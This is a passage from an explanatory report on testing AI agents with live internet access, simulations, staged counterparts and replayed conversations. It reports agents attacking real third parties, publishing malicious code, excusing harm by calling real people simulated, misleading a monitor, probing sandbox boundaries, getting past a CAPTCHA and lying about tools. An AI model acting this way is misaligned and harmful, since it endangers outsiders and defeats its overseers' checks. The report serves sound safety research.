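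A further difficulty is that the maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, and its attack harmed nobody. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. The problem seems smaller for Mythos 5, because it said in fewer than 10% of runs on the 100 simulated challenges that its tool results were fabricated. The gap between what models said and what they did also depends partly on the question they were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite answering that a real person would be harmed, but only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly did so after answering that the maintainer was real.

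The maintainer in the test was a real person, but Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation. This weakens the case for live access as a way to prevent evaluation awareness. It also weakens "it thought it was a simulation" as an excuse for misconduct in simulated tests, since a model can reach the same conclusion when real people are involved. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

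Later Claude models attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. The institute's data can't settle the question, because the newer models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

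### Who or what to blame

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, researchers and security experts drew different lessons from the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." He saw the lack of monitoring as the common failure behind several recent incidents, including tests that other organisations had connected to the internet by mistake.

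Monitoring would probably have shortened the incident, but much depends on what the monitor checks. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. A monitor that checks where data is going doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation. The monitor also has to be able to block messages, because an alert that comes after a message has reached a stranger is too late to protect them.

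Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions involved. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Similarly, Willison was surprised that the institute running the tests had no network sandboxing, and he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the missing filters.

They are right that people created the opportunity, but the set-up alone doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in only one of 35 runs, and the five other models took none in 44 runs.

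The institute accepts part of the blame. It says that the open connection had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It had some warning, because UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had reported that an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic announced in April, improved significantly on multi-step attack simulations.

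A source told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

### New rules for opening the connection

The institute no longer gives agents in cyber ranges internet access by default. Staff must justify each exception, and the institute is adding fine-grained network controls. It also promised monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task can be solved the intended way. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while it made the changes, and on 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) that it could resume most evaluations. Anthropic had also paused external cyber testing of its unreleased models,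 and restarted it after about a month with new safeguards, according to *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (The News International, 2026).

In August the institute said it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, review the case independently. In their later investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues say the institute was still sharing transcripts with METR for that review. Until METR reports, the main accounts of the incident come from the organisation that ran the test and the companies that made the models.

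Shared standards are at an early stage. OpenAI promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other AI companies, and said that its testing partner Irregular was writing a white paper on containment. UK AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

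The most concrete document so far is the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published on 12 November. It covers tests in which agents have access to tools or networks, or run with reduced safeguards. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, use credentials they can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and the institute's replays support this. The technical report suggested that clearer instructions might have prevented the incident. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25. An instruction in the main prompt might have worked better than one in a summary. But any of those three runs could have reached a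 real maintainer if the connection had been open.

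## Simulations that turned out to be connected to the real internet

UK AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet. Anthropic thought its agents couldn't, and told them so, but a misconfiguration had left some connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), these agents broke into the systems of three organisations that had no part in the tests.

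The case for simulation depends on simulated tests being harmless to outsiders, which is true only if nothing the agent does can affect anything outside the simulation. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built these tests had checked this carefully enough.

### Four break-ins

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, each with an invented company as the target. The models ran without their usual misuse filters, as in UK AISI's test.

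In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports a fourth incident.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered the systems of a real company with nearly the same name as its invented target and copied user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
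| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside computers installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's systems | The agent recognised that the company was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information | The agent used up its token budget |

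Opus 4.7 did the most damage. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data, and in one run it probably deleted a real user's record.

Mythos 5 could have done more harm if other people had installed its software. Anthropic believes that all 15 computers that installed it belonged to security companies, which install new software in isolation to check it for malware. PyPI, the public site where Mythos 5 had published the software, removed it within an hour. But one security company's scanner leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them.

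Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations from July, and neither had noticed anything. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. UK AISI, which had opened its connection on purpose, took about three days to notice a problem. That was too slow, but people who believe a simulation is sealed have even less reason to look for harm outside it.

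Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

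### Rare events in large test programmes

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If each run has a probability *p* of an intrusion and the runs are independent, then the chance of at least one intrusion in *n* runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At this rate, a researcher who does 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of breaking into somebody's systems, and a company that does 100,000 has about a 99% chance. The six runs that broke in weren't really independent, since four of them hit the same company in the same test. Counting three incidents instead of six runs lowers the 99% to 88%, which is still far too high for a test meant to be harmless.

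Even so, the simulations protected outsiders much better than deliberate live access did. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of UK AISI's live-access runs, nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review of simulations. The comparison is crude, because the tasks and models differed and UK AISI counted acts less serious than breaking into an organisation, but only a very large correction for these differences would reverse the result.

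### One testing company, several AI companies

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how an invented target ended up with the same name as a real one. The company normally checks that its fictional names don't belong to anybody, but the check missed this domain because it was little known. People register new domains all the time, so Irregular now thinks such checks need repeating before each run.

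The agents' instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated target, and the vast majority of agents stayed there. Intrusions happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot because the log of a hacking test consists largely of attacks. A monitor that flags attacks will flag nearly everything, so it has to distinguish attacks on the simulated target from attacks on outside systems.

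OpenAI reports that its models made the same mistake in Irregular's tests and attacked a real website that they took for part of the simulation. According to Reuters (2026), Meta said that one of its models hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) points out that all three AI companies relied on the same startup. One mistake could therefore affect all of their tests, even though these may have looked like separate safeguards.

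Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing the scenario with the unlucky name would not have fixed the problem.

Like UK AISI, Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs internet access. That may be so, but it doesn't justify these runs, which exposed outsiders to the risks of a live environment after Anthropic had incorrectly told the agents that they had no internet access.

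Even a correctly configured simulation can fail to contain a model. In a separate incident, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure of this incident prompted Anthropic to review its own runs.

### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of it. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realism was weak evidence that it was real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

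By the end of August, Anthropic had partly changed its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blames the set-up, but adds two possible faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In September the company settled on "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

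The change came partly from replaying the incidents. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, sometimes edited what the model had seen, and let the model continue. In longer replays, another model made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. A grader then recorded whether the harmful behaviour continued. Replays can show which piece of evidence affects the model's behaviour, but each one starts with the model's earlier misconduct in the transcript, which may make further misconduct more likely.

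The replays undermined the most encouraging part of the July account. When the researchers restarted the research model from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with an invented one. It always backed off when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real.

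The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 90% within 400. But Anthropic points out that the decisions may be strongly correlated, in which case a model that carries on once could carry on indefinitely. Either way, Anthropic was lucky in the single run it had seen in July.

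### Permission mattered more to Opus 4.7 than reality

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run on the invented company before it found the real one. The researchers replayed its attack with different evidence and measured how often it still acted against the real company.

| Change to the evidence | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get around a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
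| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A prohibition from the operator of the test | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 48, so each version probably had 48 samples. If so, the record of a real business reduced the total only from 33 samples to 32, while the notice reduced it to 11. The more serious actions fell from ten samples to one. No actions in 48 samples is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

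The record made no difference because Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real. When the researchers interrupted the run to ask, it said so 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, usually because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched. When they asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none.

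The agent's reasoning mentioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked it to estimate the probabilities of what the site was, it gave an average of 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A human security tester who saw a one in four chance of attacking a stranger would be expected to stop and check, so "recklessness" describes the agent's behaviour better than the false belief cited in July.

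The result also matters for building simulations, because this model's behaviour depended on whether anyone had forbidden access. If the real companies an agent might meet display notices forbidding access and the simulated ones don't, the simulation will make the agent look more dangerous than it is, however lifelike the websites and business records are.

### Mythos 5 changed its words but not its actions

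Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. If it sincerely believed this based on the evidence it had, better evidence should have stopped it.

The researchers tested this by replaying the point where the agent was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. When they added signs that the internet was real, the agent wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. But it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time, with or without the signs. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real site or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

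When the researchers added a blunter line saying that the site was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. During follow-up questions, it sometimes acknowledged a small chance of real harm. When the researchers then asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its plans only 7% of the time.

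These results are good evidence that the model's reasoning was biased, but they don't establish what it believed. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning. Tools that read its internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

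Momentum may be part of the explanation. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how far ahead of the harmful action it appeared. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the action, 55% when one step of its own work came in between, and 40% when three steps did.

In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 had up to 50 turns to build up momentum again, which may explain why it kept attacking despite all 16 clarifications. Momentum is also a reason for caution about the 0% in Opus 4.7's table. Anthropic saw the same fading effect in the other incidents it replayed, so a prohibition at the start of a 2,000-action run might work less well than one just before the attack.

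### Real access and the belief that the world is real

Supporters of live testing hope that an agent in a real environment will behave as it would in ordinary use. These incidents accidentally tested that hope, with discouraging results. The research model used about 50,000 tokens to work out whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. When the researchers replayed this deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

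The models were not solely to blame, because Anthropic had told them there was no internet. Telling an agent that its environment is live may not convince it, though. UK AISI openly gave its agents internet access, and Mythos 5 still decided that the people it met there were simulated. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that a company was real and attacked it anyway. Researchers who use a live environment know that the consequences are real, but they still have to check whether the agent believes this.

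Training may contribute to the problem. Anthropic suggests that because many training environments are simulations, its models may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. In one, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was right about the sandbox, but this habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell simulated environments from real ones.

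The same excuse misled Anthropic's monitor, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions from the incident. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### Repeating the incident in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to show how often models behave like this, so Anthropic built a simulated version using an internal tool related to Petri, an auditing tool. The agent gets an imitation of the internet and a capture-the-flag exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

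Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Opus 4.7, which had done the most damage in the real incidents, did so in 22%. The rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face impossible tasks with unclear limits.

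In every harmful run, the agent had stated that the environment or the people in it were fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

As in UK AISI's replays, the difficulty is that they were right. They may also have had good reasons for thinking so, since the auditor is a language model and its characters sometimes write like one.

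Since harm occurred only in runs where the agent said that something was fake,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{says fake}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{says fake})$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model calls its surroundings fake in 62% of simulated runs and does serious harm in half of those, or 31% of all runs. If it called the real internet fake in only 10% of runs, and still did serious harm in half of those, the rate would be 5%. Researchers can use the simulation to estimate how often the model does serious harm after calling its surroundings fake. They can't use it to measure how often the model mistakes a real environment for a fake one, because the simulation contains no real environment.

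The formula also leaves open what causes the attacks. A model may attack because it has concluded that nothing is real, in which case more convincing surroundings should make it behave better. Or the drive to finish the task may come first, and the model finds whatever excuse will let it continue. Removing one excuse would then only lead to another, such as that the people are actors. The replays of Mythos 5 support the second explanation, since better evidence changed what it wrote but left its actions almost unchanged. Anthropic didn't repeat those experiments in the new simulation, so it is unclear which explanation fits Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

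In UK AISI's 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 also tried to attack outsiders far more often than the other Claude models, but the newer models looked much safer than they did in Anthropic's test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's measure is broader because it also counts fake identities, and its scenarios were different. Both tests support the claim that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to attack outsiders, but neither gives a rate for the newer models that is reliable outside that test.

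Replaying the original incidents with newer models also gave mixed results. Opus 5 declined every time to continue from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost always continued from the point where the research model had begun to attack its neighbours. These replays covered only one turn and started from another model's work, so they are weak evidence about what Opus 5 would do in a run of its own.

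### Keeping a simulation closed

Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow rules much like UK AISI's new ones. It also asks them to verify that each test is isolated before it begins, and to have the model look for ways out under close human supervision.

Under one of the new rules, testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment, and a misconfiguration can make it false without anyone noticing. It then gives the agent a reason to think that a real website is fake. The first sentence is still a valid instruction if the connection is open.

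Better configuration will not help if the agent can break through the boundary, and some models try to. Anthropic gave its models programming and data tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. None of the released models that Anthropic tested reproduced the Hugging Face attack in a simplified simulation, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs.

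An easier precaution is to let the agent give up. When the researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay that started just after its target had gone offline, before it had attacked anyone. It gave up in only 40% of replays that started later, when its reasoning already addressed whether the internet was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times during the January incident, but the command for doing so didn't work.

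## Staged counterparts, blocked final actions and replayed records

Hybrid designs, which are part real and part staged, take three main forms. Researchers can play the people the agent deals with. They can let the agent use a live website but block its final request. Or they can have a new model continue conversations that real users had with an old one.

### Researchers who play the other side

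Andon Labs' staff were staged counterparts in Project Vend, the shop in Anthropic's office, where they played the wholesaler. Paper trading similarly uses a simulated exchange.

Staging is especially useful when the real action would be illegal or dangerous. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, measures the skills an agent would need to copy itself onto other computers and pay for them without human help. For these tests, the UK AI Security Institute had agents ask simulated people for money and attempt a simulated "Know Your Customer" check, in which a bank verifies who is opening an account. On the real internet, the agents could have ended up deceiving strangers and a bank.

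In 15 of the 20 task families, the best of the seven models was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, that fell to 9 of the 20. Models did well at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They talked some of the simulated people into giving them money but failed the identity check completely. The institute concluded that these models, which are now far out of date, would struggle to use the financial system without human helpers.

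Allowing ten attempts is generous, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. A real bank would probably block the applicant before the tenth application, but a staged bank can keep no record of the nine failures.

The people who build a staged bank also decide how strict it is. An agent in the real world could look for the most lenient bank, so failing one staged check is weak evidence that it would fail at every bank. Success with simulated donors is equally hard to interpret, because nobody knows how their generosity compares with real people's.

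More recently, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary work, when nobody is trying to trick them. Language models played the users in 12 tasks, in areas such as customer support and office work, so a leak need not expose anyone's real data.

Staging protects outsiders only while the agent deals with the staged counterparts. If a staged wholesaler refuses a discount, an agent whose browser can reach the live web can write to a real wholesaler instead.

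### How a staged counterpart gives itself away

A real wholesaler has reviews, an old web address and a phone number that somebody answers. An agent with a browser can look for these, and it may suspect that the company is staged if the website is a week old or the sales manager replies within four seconds at 3 a.m.

The best evidence on how convincing staged counterparts are comes from those played by language models. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which some models voiced suspicion 17 to 21% of the time. In another set of audits, models rated 95% as less realistic than real conversations.

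An unconvincing counterpart can also make an agent look safer than it is, because it tests only whether the agent can recognise obvious wrongdoing. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' ordinary audits, the characters tended to announce their harmful plans, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to help. In the more realistic audits, a plausible colleague or client slipped the harm into routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 often went along with it, even after noting the problem in its reasoning.

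People can play these parts more naturally, but they are slow and expensive. They may also steer the agent towards the behaviour they hope to see.

### Facebook's real software and invented users

In 2020, before language-model agents existed, Facebook built a test that ran simulated users on its real platform. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, describe bots that sent each other messages and friend requests through the same hundreds of millions of lines of code that served real users. Some bots followed fixed rules, and others learned by trial and error.

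To study scams, Facebook's engineers rewarded one bot for finding suitable victims and had other bots behave like likely victims. They then varied what the bots could see and do, looking for restrictions that hindered the scammer bot without much affecting normal users. Hiding potential victims might work even if Facebook couldn't tell who the scammers were. Facebook (2020) also mentions bots that tried to buy guns or drugs.

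Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish "platform realism" (how far a test uses the real platform) from "end user realism" (how closely the bots behave like people). Some questions need only platform realism. Bots that messaged each other regularly were enough to find certain faults in Facebook's messaging service, because those faults reduced the number of messages sent. A study of scams also needs believable scammers and victims, which are much harder to build.

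Even the platform wasn't entirely real, because the bots called Facebook's internal code directly instead of using the website. They could not have revealed that a confusing button was helping scammers. The project was still at the research stage in July 2020, so it shows that the design was feasible but gives less evidence of how well it worked.

Facebook used privacy restrictions and limits on its bots' actions to keep them away from real users. Some bots could look at real data but not change it. But reading can itself change data, since opening a message can mark it as read, so Ahlgren and colleagues count fetching a message as an action.

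The remaining risk was that bots would slow down or crash the real service, or distort the company's statistics. To keep the statistics accurate, the platform had to label the bot accounts. Researchers doing this with modern agents would have to hide the label, since it would reveal the test to any agent that found it.

### Letting the agent do everything except submit

Researchers can block an agent's actions on websites they don't own by putting software between the agent's browser and the internet. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 153 everyday tasks, including shopping, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites. The agents could browse, log in and fill in forms, but the software blocked the request that would have placed the order or sent the application.

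Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GLM-5 completed 24.2%. The other five models scored between 3.3% and 19%, and there were 68 tasks that none of the eight solved. People typically needed about four and a half minutes per task. GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is weak evidence about its ability, because it gave up in more than half of its runs. All these models are from early 2026 or earlier.

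Testing on live websites revealed problems that would not have appeared on a copy. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and found that anti-bot barriers had stopped the agent in eight of them. Agents were also easy to spot because they typed with 3 to 16 milliseconds between keys, compared with about 200 for people, and never moved the mouse.

### A job application, step by step

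Using the parts that Zhang and colleagues describe, an application for an office job in Toronto would go roughly like this.

1. A person makes the application in a browser that records everything and identifies the request that would send it. The researchers note its web address, its type and the fields it must contain.
2. The agent receives a clean browser, a disposable email address and the résumé of an invented applicant, Alex Green.
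3. It searches the live job site and opens the advertisement. The site's operator sees an ordinary visit, or perhaps a suspicious one.
4. It creates an account and confirms it by email. Alex is fictional, but the account is real.
5. It uploads the résumé and answers the employer's questions, which the site may save as a draft.
6. It clicks "Submit". The software recognises the request, saves a copy and blocks it before it leaves the browser.
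7. A language model compares the copy and the rest of the run with the person's application, and decides whether the agent passed.

The saved copy shows whether the agent attached the right résumé and told the truth. This check matters because Sonnet 4.6 passed a task on the Make-A-Wish charity's site even though it had made up a phone number. The job tasks were among the hardest. Zhang and colleagues give separate job results for six models. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed one of the eight tasks, and the other five models completed none.

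### What happens after the block, and what gets past it

No employer reads Alex's application, so the agent gets no reply whether it lies about Alex's qualifications or tells the truth. The test therefore can't show whether a recruiter would have rejected the application, asked about a gap in the résumé or offered an interview. It also can't show whether the agent would have invented an explanation for the gap if asked.

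The design also rules out long chains of consequential actions. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks if blocking a single request wouldn't be enough to control their effects. Researchers testing a shop agent that orders stock, sells it and then deals with complaints would have to block a request at every step, and blocking the first order would leave the agent with no stock to sell.

The block can also interfere with the measurement. In a shopping task, Sonnet 4.6 was still typing the delivery address when the run ended after 173 seconds, too soon to have reached either time limit. The shop's page had sent an early version of the order with an empty address, which triggered the blocking software, and a blocked request can end a run. The test itself may therefore have cut the agent off, though Zhang and colleagues treat the run as a failure to finish the job.

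The software blocked the right request in all 153 human runs, but agents are less predictable than the people who demonstrated the tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that one application for a flat on the property site Zillow turned into a contact message on another site, viewit.ca. The software for that task was set to block a request to Zillow, so it wasn't designed to catch a message to viewit.ca.

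The eight models passed 215 of the 1,224 runs, but the software blocked a final request in only 111 runs. At least 104 passes therefore involved no blocked request. Some of these occurred because the scoring rules let an agent pass by reaching a phone verification it couldn't complete. In others, the agent might have submitted something in a form the software didn't recognise.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this among the 177,687 other requests that could have changed something on a server. They found 464 with words such as "submit" or "payment", and none of these completed an irreversible action. This is reassuring about orders, but a search for such words could miss a message to a landlord.

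A stricter design would block every such request unless the researchers had approved it. But the agents sent about 145 of them per run, nearly all for advertising, security checks and loading content. Blocking them all would break many of the websites, so researchers would have to work out which ones each site needs.

The websites' operators remain outsiders, and they receive visits, accounts for invented people and abandoned shopping carts. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to respect websites' policies and say the benchmark is not intended for bypassing barriers against bots. But in their scoring rules they expect agents to try to solve CAPTCHAs, and GLM-5 sent fake touches and mouse clicks to get past Zillow's. An operator who put up that barrier probably would not consider this respectful.

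### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can avoid contact with outsiders altogether by testing models on records of real use. OpenAI researchers published work on such "production evaluations" in December 2025. A larger study from June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave.

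The researchers cut off a recent conversation after a random user message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or giving unsafe advice about self-harm. The share of bad replies is the forecast for how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with it.

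They measure how far off a forecast was with the factor

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

so that predicting half the true rate counts as much as predicting double. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5. These are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

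| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating things it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because it predicted a threefold rise before release. The last was off by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about 3.

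Across all 20 behaviours, the replay did not clearly beat the simple assumption that rates would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of them, but its average score on the researchers' main measure was slightly worse. The researchers stress that it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison favours the replay, because an assumption of no change is bound to be wrong when the rate changes. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

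Replay predicted changes in behaviour better than the usual alternative, a collection of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the prompts.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. This splits the error into two parts:

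$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}} = \frac{\text{rate on old conversations}}{\text{rate on new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{rate on new conversations}}{\text{actual}}$$

Forecast errors come partly from users changing what they ask and partly from differences between the replay and the real service. Those differences caused most of the large errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21, so better engineering could make the forecasts considerably more reliable.

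The replayed conversations were also believable. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out the model.

### Recordings that can't answer back

A recording contains only reactions to what the old model did. If the old agent listed the files in a folder and the new one deletes them, the recording has no result for the deletion. For ChatGPT, the researchers avoided this problem by generating only one reply. But an agent's single turn can include hundreds of actions, each depending on the result of the last.

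Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the missing results. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent and replaced the final turn of each. That model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past results. It also had read-only access to network services, although Facebook's engineers would caution that lookups can have side effects too.

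A judge model then tried to tell the replay from the original. It mistook the replay for the original 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the two apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues' best audits of Sonnet 4.6 across all scenarios reached only 26%, but the conversations in those audits were entirely invented, whereas here both versions shared a real beginning. The researchers had also tuned the replay against this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might spot it more easily.

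The inventing model predicts what the agent would see if it took a given action. Li and colleagues, in their survey of simulated environments, call this kind of model a text world model. The further the new agent departs from the old one's path, the less the recording helps and the more the test becomes an ordinary simulation. The recording is therefore of little help when the agent takes a new and drastic action, which is when a developer most needs to know what would happen next.

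Replays can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Users may give a more capable model tasks that nobody gave the old one, and a replay would not include those tasks.

### Whose conversations are they?

Replay moves the risk from strangers who might receive an agent's message to people whose words are in the records. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed identifying information and published only totals.

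These are sensible precautions, but a general privacy setting is weaker consent than an agreement to join a particular study. Users also write about other people. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to help a colleague with a drinking problem may have agreed to share her data, but her colleague hasn't. Removing names may not protect the colleague's privacy if the story is recognisable.

Privacy also limits who can check the results. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that governments and independent researchers need realistic tests too. These groups can use WildChat, a public collection of anonymised conversations whose contributors explicitly agreed to their release in exchange for free ChatGPT access. Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. That is a good result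 for conversations from 2023 and 2024, but WildChat is a poor starting point for testing agents because it consists of chats.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Reactions from others | Believability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
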